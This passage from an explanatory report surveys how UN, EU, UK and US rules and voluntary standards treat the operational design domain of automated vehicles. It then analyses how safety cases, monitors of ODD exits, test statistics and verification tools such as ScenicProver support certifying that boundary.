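Regulation 157 covers only motorway features. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted rules for automated driving systems in general, including fully driverless ones (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules have two versions: draft UN Regulation 185, for countries that use type approval, and a global technical regulation that countries without type approval can also adopt.

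Governments can still object to Regulation 185 after the vote. The official notice from the United Nations (2026) gives them six months from 30 July 2026 to do so. If no more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will come into force at the end of January 2027. UN News (2026) instead reported that it would come into force in about a month.

The new rules require the manufacturer to describe the ODD, including its geographical limits, roads, weather, lighting and traffic. The manufacturer must then submit a safety case, which a type approval authority or a designated assessor reviews, depending on the jurisdiction (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The rules rely more on this safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on tests with fixed pass marks, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs'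 *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Sidley likewise found no quantitative performance requirements in the draft global regulation.

This flexibility helps ODD monitoring because a safety case can set limits, such as on rain, to suit each car's sensors. But it also leaves more to the assessor's judgement. The UK has pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching provisions for assessing them, according to meeting documents listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

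In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council were already proposing that a vehicle go directly to a minimal risk condition if there is too little time for a handover. This would help after a late detection, when waiting ten seconds for a driver may be more dangerous than stopping. They also want to clarify that an early notice to prepare does not count as the start of the handover, so a car could alert its driver well before the boundary without using up the time allowed for the handover. A separate proposal for the UN guidance, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), would clarify that vehicles must aim to stop in a safe location after an ODD exit, whether or not the feature relies on a human to take over.

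According to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the rules assume that a system's software will not keep learning in the vehicle in ways that change how it drives. A developer could still train a monitor in simulation, but would have to freeze it before release.

China has based its mandatory standard on the draft global regulation, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that the Chinese standard will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027.

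### The European Union and the United Kingdom

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which is in force, requires manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to set measurable limits for the ODD. The vehicle must recognise when the ODD's conditions are met, detect when they no longer hold, and anticipate exits. These conditions include rain, snow, fog, light and road markings if they are part of the ODD. At the boundary, the vehicle must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre and alert the on-board or remote operator.

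Requiring a system to anticipate exits from its operational design domain is stricter than requiring it to detect them. If the motorway feature detected the end of its permitted road only on reaching it, it would fail this requirement even if it then stopped safely.

EU rules originally limited such vehicles to 1,500 registrations per type a year. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) allowed unlimited numbers of vehicles with automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. The system must check the conditions against its ODD before the feature starts or stops. The operating manual must include a process for assessing planned changes to the ODD. The approval authority, rather than the manufacturer, sets the pass and fail criteria for the tests.

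The amendment also allows a car to continue immediately, without going to a minimal risk condition, if it confirms that an apparent exit from its ODD was false. A brief error in the car's estimated position, for example, could cause such a false alarm. This rule is sensible in a car park, where an unnecessary stop can block a ramp. The amendment does not specify how long the error may last, so the developer still has to decide when to treat an apparent exit as real.

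Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government may authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally. The authorisation identifies the locations and circumstances in which it may do so, which are in effect a state-approved ODD. A company called the authorised self-driving entity is responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally. A feature that relies on a person in the car must be able to issue a transition demand, give the person time to respond, and deal safely with a failure to respond. The Act leaves detailed requirements to later regulations, and in 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the full scheme in the second half of 2027.

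The UK government keeps a list of self-driving vehicles under an older law. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* explains that a vehicle approved under Regulation 157 should qualify for the list if its ODD includes the UK. The agency still reviews each approval, because a system may have passed its tests abroad without encountering British road signs.

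### Federal silence and California's permits

US federal standards mostly cover equipment and crash protection. They do not require a manufacturer to declare an ODD, detect its limits or respond in a particular way when the vehicle leaves it. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* describes research into how 81 of these standards apply to new vehicle designs, including automated ones. NHTSA can still order a recall if a vehicle poses an unreasonable risk to safety, and this power covers driving software. Waymo's flood and roadworks recalls therefore had a legal basis even though no standard defined the limits of its ODD.

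The global regulation will not change this automatically. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of it, and must explain in writing if it cannot. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not turn the text into federal regulations. One difficulty is that federal law requires safety standards to be specific and objective, while a safety case allows each manufacturer to make its own argument.

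NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance. It opened a public consultation in July 2026 and plans to accept comments until July 2027. The proposed topics include safety cases, roadworks and driverless deployment.

U.S. Representative Bob Latta introduced H.R. 7390, the SELF DRIVE Act, in February 2026. According to Sidley, it would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and aim to replace varying state rules with a federal framework. The Stay in Your Lane Act, by Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, would address the boundary more directly by requiring manufacturers to define an ODD and keep their vehicles inside it.

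California already has such a rule, in the deployment regulations it introduced in 2018. A manufacturer applying for a permit must describe the ODD and identify common conditions that the vehicle cannot handle, such as fog, black ice or roadworks. It must also certify that the vehicle is designed to be incapable of driving autonomously outside the ODD, and explain how the vehicle will respond if it ends up outside it anyway. The Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether to grant the permit, and the manufacturer needs further approval to widen the ODD. A robotaxi company also needs permission from the state's utilities commission to carry paying passengers.

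If "incapable" is taken literally, the rule requires a perfect monitor for every condition on the list. A manufacturer can reliably stop a car from starting in the wrong city, because the car tracks its position, but can't make it incapable of driving on black ice unless the car can detect the ice. In practice, the manufacturer certifies how it has designed the car, which is easier to establish than how the car will perform on every road.

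### What the voluntary standards add

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case without prescribing particular tests or pass marks. The developer must define the ODD in enough detail to support the safety argument and explain how the vehicle will detect and handle departures from it. The standard's long lists of matters to consider can help a developer notice a condition missing from the ODD. The developer must also track safety performance indicators after deployment. For an ODD monitor, one indicator could be how often cars encounter conditions the developer had not anticipated.

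ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when nothing is broken. In the earlier example of low sun on a wet road, the camera works as designed but the network cannot find the lane. The standard calls this a functional insufficiency. It classifies scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them, and requires developers to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. Developers may do this by restricting the ODD, but the vehicle must then be able to enforce the restriction. They must also watch for new hazards once the vehicles are in service.

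These standards supplement ISO 34503, which covers how to write down the ODD. A developer can legally ignore all three unless a regulation or contract requires compliance. If a developer breaches a legal duty, an authority can refuse approval, withdraw a permit or impose penalties. Voluntary standards can still matter in court, where a lawyer may ask why a company did not follow established practice.

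### The regimes compared

| Regime | Status in late 2026 | Who sets the ODD | Detecting its limits | Response to an exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | In force | Manufacturer, within fixed limits on roads and speed | System must recognise every situation that requires a handover | Transition demand, then a stop if the driver does not respond |
| Draft UN Regulation 185 | Adopted by the UN forum but not yet in force | Manufacturer, subject to review of the safety case | Manufacturer must show that the system manages its limits safely | Handover or minimal risk condition |
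| EU 2022/1426 | In force; valet parking rules added in March | Manufacturer, subject to type approval | System must detect and anticipate exits | Minimal risk manoeuvre |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Law since 2024; full scheme planned for 2027 | Government authorises locations and circumstances | Details left to regulations | Transition demand where a user is in charge; otherwise left to regulations |
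| US federal rules | No ODD standard; bills introduced | Manufacturer | No specific duty | No specific duty, but recalls are possible |
| California permits | In force | Manufacturer proposes, state approves | Vehicle must be designed to be incapable of autonomous driving outside the ODD | Manufacturer describes it in the application |

None of these regimes sets a numerical limit on missed ODD exits or requires a monitor separate from the driving system, and neither does UL 4600 or ISO 21448. A developer can build the monitor into the driving software or run it on separate hardware, as long as the authority accepts the evidence.

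The nearest thing to a numerical limit is in the EU regulation, which suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one in ten million hours, as an indicative target for overall safety. This says little about the monitor. If one missed exit in 10,000 caused a death, the system could miss one every 1,000 hours and just meet the target. If only one in a million did, it could miss one every ten hours. (Both rates are invented.)

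The European Commission is working on measures of safety in service. Its October 2026 presentation, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, reports tests on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. A measure based on following distance distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Such a measure could show that a fleet is driving dangerously, but not whether its cars have left their ODD. How to record what happens after an exit is also unsettled, and a UK paper for the same meeting considers three options.

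Regulators may eventually require more of some designs. Japan has proposed examining end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to driving decisions, because it is hard to tell why such a model made a given decision.

### Who decides when the domain may grow

Developers and their critics disagree mostly about extensions to the ODD. A robotaxi company may want to add a district, then night driving, then freeways, and each time someone has to decide whether the evidence for the old ODD also supports the new one.

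Developers can argue that they should set the ODD because they know which sensors the system has, where its networks fail and what they have tested. An authority would need months to learn as much. Developers can also act quickly. Waymo restricted its whole fleet on the day of the San Antonio flood, and a rule requiring approval for every change could have delayed this. Slow approval could also lead to deaths by delaying an expansion of the ODD, if the car drives more safely than the people it would replace. Developers might also respond to slow approvals by declaring a very broad ODD at the start.

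Critics object that developers earn more as the ODD grows and should not be the only judges of whether that ODD is safe. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, told NHTSA that without independent assessment, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". It suggested that the agency assess the claims itself or require independent experts to do so. It also wants crash reports to state whether the vehicle was outside its ODD, whether it requested human intervention, and how far the fleet had driven. NHTSA's crash report form has included a question about the ODD, but the agency has allowed companies to keep the answer confidential.

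Consumer Reports also wants states and cities to keep their powers over these vehicles. In its December 2024 survey of 2,130 US adults, 52% wanted their local government to keep the power to decide whether and how autonomous vehicles may use local roads, while 21% did not. The survey doesn't show whether local officials would make better decisions. They know which streets flood and where schools are, but they may have little expertise in assessing neural networks.

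The arguments about speed support letting developers narrow the ODD without permission. They are weaker for widening it, because a company can usually keep operating in the old area while an authority reviews the new one. The strongest objection to reviewing every extension is that many are trivial, such as adding a single street to a robotaxi's map.

Draft UN guidance described by GlobalAutoRegs is meant to separate small extensions from large ones. A new area that falls within the existing ODD might not require a change to the ODD, provided the manufacturer has considered the conditions there. If traffic laws or behaviour differ from those the system has shown it can handle, the manufacturer would have to amend the safety case. The distinction is reasonable but depends on how complete the ODD is. A new city may have the same road types, speed limits and rainfall as the old one, but also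 low-lying roads that flood within minutes. If the ODD has no entry for flooding, the new city can appear to fall inside it.

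## Whether a monitor can support certification of the boundary

An assessor who has to decide whether a robotaxi may drive in a new city will usually start with the developer's safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe in stated conditions. For a vehicle with an ODD, the core of the argument is short:

1. The system is safe inside its ODD.
2. The monitor keeps the system inside its ODD or triggers a safe response when conditions change.
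3. The system is therefore safe in use.

Gyllenhammar, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation*, explain why developers argue this way. An ODD limits where the system may drive, and therefore what the developer has to verify. If the motorway feature's ODD excludes snow, the developer needs no evidence about driving in snow but must still show that the car will not drive in it.

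The monitor does not have to check every ODD condition during the drive. *ESPLANADE* (Warg, 2020), the final report of a Swedish research project on safety arguments, describes four ways for a vehicle to stay inside its ODD. Engineers can build a condition, such as a maximum speed, into the feature. The system can check a condition before it accepts a trip. Developers can settle some conditions in advance, for example by permitting only roads with a central barrier. The vehicle must measure the remaining conditions, such as rain, during the drive. The fewer conditions it has to measure while driving, the less the safety case depends on the monitor.

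### What evidence the premises need

To support the first premise, the developer needs tests, simulations and driving records that cover the ODD in realistic proportions. A million kilometres of driving in sunshine provide little evidence about an ODD that includes moderate rain.

The second premise needs evidence that the monitor detects exits, that it does so early enough, and that the response works. Testing the response only on dry roads is not enough, because the car may already be outside its ODD when it stops. *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems* (Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues, 2021) adds that a vehicle needs a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions to cope with different failures. A car that has lost its side cameras, for example, may be able to stop in its lane but not cross to the hard shoulder.

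*A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren, 2025) presents a later version of the argument that treats the two premises as separate goals. The developer has to show both that the models behind the car's decisions are valid within the ODD and that the car remains within it.

Both premises have to refer to the same boundary. Suppose engineers test the motorway feature in rain of up to 7.6 mm/h and set the monitor to the same limit, but the rain sensor reads 25% too low. The monitor then accepts real rain of up to about 10.1 mm/h, so between 7.6 and 10.1 mm/h the car drives in untested conditions without an alarm. The conclusion does not follow, even if the tests of the driving system and the monitor's code are both flawless.

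To support certification, a monitor must accept only conditions that the engineers have tested. The developer could meet this requirement by lowering the alarm threshold to a reading of 5.7 mm/h or by testing the car in rain of up to 10.1 mm/h. A monitor that also rejects some tested conditions does not invalidate the argument for certification.

A learned model's scope may not match the written conditions, and the mismatch may be harder to find. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, attribute the mismatch to the network processing arrays of numbers rather than roads and weather. They mention the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated test vehicle kept changing its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle and lost information about her path. Nothing about the road type or the weather would have led a tester to look for this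 failure. Ryan and McDermid warn that tests based only on the written domain can create false confidence. They propose probing the network to find its actual domain and building monitors around that, but they are unsure how feasible this is.

### How missed exits can outweigh the risk inside the domain

Developers put most of their testing into the first premise, but much of the risk can come from the second. Suppose that a car leaves its ODD once every 100 hours, that its monitor misses 1% of exits, and that one missed exit in ten leads to harm. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The rate of harm from missed exits alone is:

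0.01 exits per hour × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00001 per hour

If ODD exits that the monitor misses lead to one harm per 100,000 hours, and the car causes harm once per million hours inside its ODD, then missed exits cause ten times as much harm. Halving the risk inside the ODD would lower the combined rate by less than 5%, while halving the monitor's miss rate would lower it by about 45%.

Stopping in response to an alarm can also cause harm, for instance if another car runs into the stationary vehicle. If one stop in 1,000 leads to harm, and the monitor raises one false alarm every 100 hours, each of which stops the vehicle, then false alarms lead to harm once every 100,000 hours on average.

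| Source of harm | Calculation | Harms per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Driving inside the ODD | assumed | 1 |
| Missed exits | 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 10 |
| Stops after detected exits | 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.001 | 9.9 |
| Stops after false alarms | 0.01 × 0.001 | 10 |

Of about 31 harms per million hours, only one happens during normal driving inside the ODD. A monitor that never missed an exit would still leave about 21 harms. Making the monitor more sensitive to reduce missed exits could increase the total if false alarms rose enough.

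The result depends heavily on the assumptions. A shuttle on a fenced route may leave its ODD only once a year, and an exit that the monitor misses may be harmless if the boundary is a business restriction, such as a district boundary. But a safety case that reports only the risk inside the ODD omits the risk outside it, which can be far larger.

Warg describes a quantitative risk norm, which sets limits on all these sources together. The developer decides how often the vehicle may cause each class of consequence, from minor damage to deaths. These rates form a fixed budget, which the developer then divides among types of incident. If the budget in the example allowed one harm per million hours from missed exits, the monitor could miss at most 0.1% of exits.

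### How many exits a test needs

To show that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of exits, engineers can put it through *n* exits and require it to detect every one. A monitor that misses exactly 1% passes this test with probability 0.99ⁿ. For 95% confidence, that probability must be no more than 5%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

The engineers therefore need 299 exits without a miss, far fewer than Hoeffding's bound would require. The table also gives the driving time needed if exits occur naturally once every 100 hours.

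| Claimed miss rate | Exits without a miss | Hours of driving |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 2,900 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 29,900 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 299,500 |

A hundred cars that each drive ten hours a day would need about a month to collect 299 exits and about ten months to collect 2,995. A large company could do this, but its engineers would have to keep the monitor unchanged throughout.

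The test is also hard to pass. A monitor that misses 0.5% of exits, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of detecting all 299. With a true miss rate of 0.1%, its chance of passing rises to about 74%. Engineers can instead plan a test that allows one miss, but it requires 473 exits, and they have to choose it before testing begins.

The assumption that exits are independent is harder to justify. If 50 cars drive into the same storm, their rain sensors may all succeed or fail together, so the storm should count as closer to one exit than to 50. The mix of exits matters as well. Suppose that 90% of exits are motorway ends, which the monitor always detects from the map, and 10% involve ice, of which the monitor misses one in ten. The overall miss rate is 1%, but every miss happens on ice. If half of those misses lead to harm, they cause one harm per 20,000 hours, five times the rate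 in the first calculation. Developers therefore need to test the most dangerous types of exit separately, with 299 exits of each type to make the same claim for each.

Testing the monitor also requires a way, independent of the monitor, to tell when the vehicle has left its operational design domain. Engineers can install a more accurate rain gauge beside the road or wet a test track to a known depth. Staging exits is much faster than waiting for them, but it tests the monitor only on exits the engineers thought of.

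### Learning and testing in the same simulator

A simulator can easily produce 299 exits, or 299,000, and record exactly when each one happens. But if the engineers trained the monitor in the same simulator, the test has the same omissions as the training. If the simulator contains no ice on bridges, for example, the monitor learns nothing about it, and no test run reveals the gap.

A formula from Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, helps to explain the problem. They calculate a network's error rate by adding up the probabilities of all the inputs on which it is wrong. Applied to a monitor, this gives:

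miss rate = Σ miss(x) · O(x)

Here *x* is a kind of exit, miss(*x*) is 1 if the monitor misses it and 0 otherwise, and O(*x*) is the share of exits of that kind. Ice on bridges has a share of zero in the simulator, so missing it adds nothing to the simulated miss rate. If 5% of real exits are of kinds that the simulator leaves out, and the monitor misses them all, its real miss rate is at least 5%, however well it did in the test. With the earlier figures, missed exits would cause 50 harms per million hours instead of ten. Running more simulations would make the estimate of the simulated miss rate more precise, but the estimate would still leave out these exits.

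Testing on independent data is one remedy. A separate team can build the test scenes, preferably in another simulator, or use recordings from real roads. This exposes mistakes specific to the first simulator, such as unrealistic reflections on wet asphalt. It is less likely to reveal missing conditions, since two teams that start from the same taxonomy may leave out the same ones.

Engineers can also check the simulator against the physical world. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, recommend that developers justify their confidence in both the modelled behaviour and the software that runs the simulator. If engineers have to adjust the driving system to work in the simulator, they need to justify that too, because they are then testing a slightly different system. Repeating a sample of simulated exits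 on a test track would show whether the monitor raises its alarm at the same point in both. In their 2025 argument, Gyllenhammar and colleagues include reliable simulation tools as a separate goal and concede that qualifying these tools needs more work.

Only data from real driving can reveal a condition that nobody thought to simulate. Bensalem and colleagues recommend using recorded data to estimate, for instance, how likely a system is to run without failure for the next hour. They accept that tests before release may be insufficient because some of the uncertainty about the environment is still unknown then. But the assessor has to approve the car before most of the driving data exists, so early approval has to rest on other safeguards, such as a small fleet or low speeds.

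### Why the list may never be complete

Philip Koopman and Frank Fratrik, who have worked on various autonomous vehicle projects, doubt that anyone can list everything a developer needs to consider. Their paper *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?* (2019) sorts the relevant factors along four axes: the ODD, the objects and events the vehicle must respond to, its manoeuvres, and its faults. The entries include special traffic rules during a hurricane evacuation, street festivals, half-filled tankers and smashed insects on a sensor. Koopman and Fratrik call the list "almost certainly incomplete".

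The blog post *Operational Design Domain (ODD) for Autonomous Systems* listed the ODD entries and asked readers what was missing. One reader suggested opportunities for malicious exploitation. The paper does cover attacks, but under responses to faults, so even an experienced developer may look for a factor in the wrong place.

A complete list would not be enough either, because factors can be dangerous in combination, as with high speed on a wet road. Koopman and Fratrik require the developer either to show that the system handles each combination across the four axes or to exclude it. The vehicle must then recognise the excluded combinations as well.

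Developers also cannot ignore unlikely cases. If something happens once in a million hours of driving, a fleet of 4,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day will encounter it about every 25 days. A monitor has no rule for a condition that nobody has listed, and a learned monitor may have no examples of it.

Koopman and Fratrik still want developers to use lists, and to share them across the industry so that companies do not repeat known mistakes. They also point out that a limited ODD removes many entries. Weiß, Zeller and colleagues (2024) set a stricter standard: developers must define the ODD completely and consistently, because requirements, tests and the safety case all build on it.

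Gyllenhammar and colleagues offered a partial answer in 2020. They suggest starting from a particular use case, such as a self-driving truck on the motorway between two terminals, and structuring the ODD around its operating conditions. The developer then has to describe one kind of trip rather than everything that can happen on a road. Warg explains that developers should quantify the external conditions from data and can argue that the resulting model is "adequately complete" if the data are representative.

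This makes the task far more manageable, but representative data provide little evidence about rare conditions. If a condition never appears in 100,000 hours of recordings, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that it occurs less than about once every 33,000 hours. The fleet of 4,000 cars could still encounter it every day. The argument is convincing for rain on the truck's route but much weaker for a bridge washing away.

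The quantitative risk norm approaches completeness differently, by classifying incidents instead of their causes. If a car hits a cyclist, the crash counts as a collision with a vulnerable road user, whether the cause was ice, a street festival or something nobody had listed. Warg notes that developers can make such a classification complete by definition, and the 2025 argument allows for a general category of other losses. No harm then falls outside the safety requirements. The developer still has to estimate how often unlisted conditions will cause these incidents, which again requires data from real driving.

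### Rules, learned monitors and simple checkers

No monitor can cover everything, so an assessor has to establish what a particular monitor covers. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Renault and other organisations, identifies two main differences between learned and conventional software. Conventional software follows instructions and is essentially deterministic, whereas the behaviour of learned software depends largely on data and results from a statistical process.

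For a rule-based monitor, an assessor can read a rule such as "raise an alarm when rainfall exceeds 7.6 mm/h" and verify that the code applies it to every possible reading. It remains uncertain whether the readings are accurate and whether 7.6 mm/h is the right limit. Engineers can investigate these questions separately, using a rain gauge to check the readings and driving tests to check the limit.

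A learned monitor combines the measurement and the limit in one function, so the assessor usually has to test them together and examine the training data. Like the box monitor, it needs new tests each time it is retrained. Between updates, however, a learned monitor can always give the same output for the same input, so it is not unpredictable in the sense critics sometimes suggest.

The test with 299 exits and Hoeffding's bound are the same for learned and rule-based monitors. A learned monitor that passes the test has better evidence than a rule-based monitor that nobody has tested with real sensors. The rule-based monitor has the advantage when something changes, because a new rain limit, for example, doesn't affect the rule about road types.

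Many engineers would rather not trust a complex component at all. In a layered design, sometimes called a doer-checker architecture, a complex component proposes what the car should do, and a much simpler checker accepts the proposal or rejects it and hands over to a fallback. The developer can concentrate the most rigorous verification on the checker and the fallback, which are small enough to verify that way. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend such architectures because they reduce the trust needed in machine-learning components.

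Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) use an automatic braking system with this structure as a case study in *ScenicProver*. A controller sets the throttle to keep a certain distance from the car ahead. A safety filter between the controller and the brakes commands full braking whenever the estimated distance falls below a safe minimum, whatever the controller requests. They prove that the filter always does this, but do not prove anything about the controller.

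The proof applies only to the estimated distance. If the sensors give a distance of 40 metres when the car ahead is 15 metres away, the filter may let the controller accelerate without violating the theorem. The controller uses the same estimate, so it and the filter can fail together. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore advise developers not to assume that failures are independent, and to use experimental data on how they coincide where possible. This is a reason to give an ODD monitor at least one measurement that the main driving system does not use.

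### Joining tests, proofs and assumptions

A safety case for such a system contains a proof about the filter, test results for the sensors, and assumptions about the brakes. An assessor has to work out what they establish together. ScenicProver, which Vin and colleagues released in November 2025, automates part of that work. It builds on Scenic, the language for random traffic scenes that Cluitmans used, and on Lean 4, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

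Engineers divide the system into components and write a contract for each. A contract consists of an assumption and a guarantee, for example that in clear air the laser reports the distance to within a certain error. They can support a contract with simulation tests, a proof or an explicit assumption. The tool then combines the results. If one contract holds with probability at least *p*₁ and another with at least *p*₂, both hold with probability at least:

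p₁ + p₂ − 1

For instance, if the car is safe inside its ODD in 99.9% of runs and the monitor works correctly in 99% of them, both are true in at least 98.9% of runs. If the pieces of evidence are independent, their confidence levels multiply. Two results at 95% confidence give about 90% together, and twenty give only 36%. A safety case with many parts therefore needs much higher confidence in each. Testing for a miss rate below 1% takes 299 exits at 95% confidence and 688 at 99.9%.

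In the braking case study, the car has three distance sensors. The radar is guaranteed to be accurate if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. The system uses the median of the three readings. If the radar and the laser are both within the permitted error, the median must be too, however wrong the camera is. Vin and colleagues proved this, so they did not have to test the 35% of situations in which both guarantees apply and could run all their tests on the other 65%.

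After eight hours of simulation, the tool established with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance with a probability of at least 94.59%. Testing without the sensor guarantees gave a lower bound of 91.55% for the same time and confidence. The combined method exceeded that bound within 15 minutes. In a second case study, a drone had to fly along a wall in the wind, and the sensor and actuator guarantees covered 53% of situations. Using these guarantees raised the eight-hour bound from 99.61% to 99.81%, at 99.9% confidence.

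These results improve what the developer can demonstrate without making the vehicles safer. A bound of 94.59% is far too low for a public road, because it allows the car to get too close in more than one run in twenty.

Much of the gain comes from assumptions. Vin and colleagues took the sensor guarantees and the braking performance as given, assigning the latter a probability of at least 99%. Their case study contained no actual camera network, because they simulated sensor readings by adding artificial errors to the true distance. They state that the result is sound only for the simulated system, and leave the gap between simulation and reality to later work. The circularity problem therefore remains, but the tool prints a tree of all the proofs, tests and assumptions behind the result, so an assessor can see where the argument depends on the simulator.

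Vin and colleagues spent significant time writing the proofs for the braking system by hand, but produced those for the drone in a few minutes with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. The assessor does not need to trust the AI, because ScenicProver generates the statements to be proved and Lean checks every proof.

An ODD monitor would fit into this scheme. Suppose a developer restricted the braking system to the 35% of situations in which the sensors are guaranteed to work. The perception result would then hold without any tests, but only as long as the monitor correctly detected that the air was clear and the vehicle ahead was wide enough. The developer would therefore need evidence of the monitor's miss rate instead of evidence about the distance sensors.

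### When field data justify moving the boundary

Kuhn, Thonhofer and colleagues observe in *System and ODD descriptions and their consequences for Vehicle Safety* that driving functions generally start with limited ODDs, which developers gradually extend. Gyllenhammar and colleagues' 2025 argument requires developers to keep collecting operational data that can confirm or refute their models, and re-evaluate the models whenever the ODD changes.

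Field data seldom justify a wider ODD by themselves, because the cars drive mostly inside the current one. Ten million hours in rain below 7.6 mm/h do not show that the motorway feature can handle 10 mm/h. To collect data in heavier rain, the developer can use test drivers or have the system calculate its decisions while a human drives. Hours accumulate slowly in such a narrow band of conditions, and the developer would need about 1.5 million of them without any harm to show with 95% confidence that the car causes fewer than two harms per million hours. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from near misses, perception errors and simulations.

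A wider ODD can still make the car safer, because the car leaves it less often. Suppose the new rain limit halves the number of exits but doubles the risk inside the ODD from 1 to 2 harms per million hours. Missed exits then cause 5 harms instead of 10, and the total falls from 11 to 7. However, the remaining exits now begin in heavier rain. If this doubles the chance that a missed exit leads to harm, the total rises to 12. The developer therefore needs new data on both the driving system and the monitor, including how often the monitor misses rain above the new limit.

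Narrowing the ODD requires less evidence. A single serious failure can show that a permitted condition is unsafe, even if nobody knows how often it occurs. But if a developer excludes flooded roads and the monitor misses half of them, the risk from the missed roads remains, and it now undermines the second premise of the safety case instead of the first.
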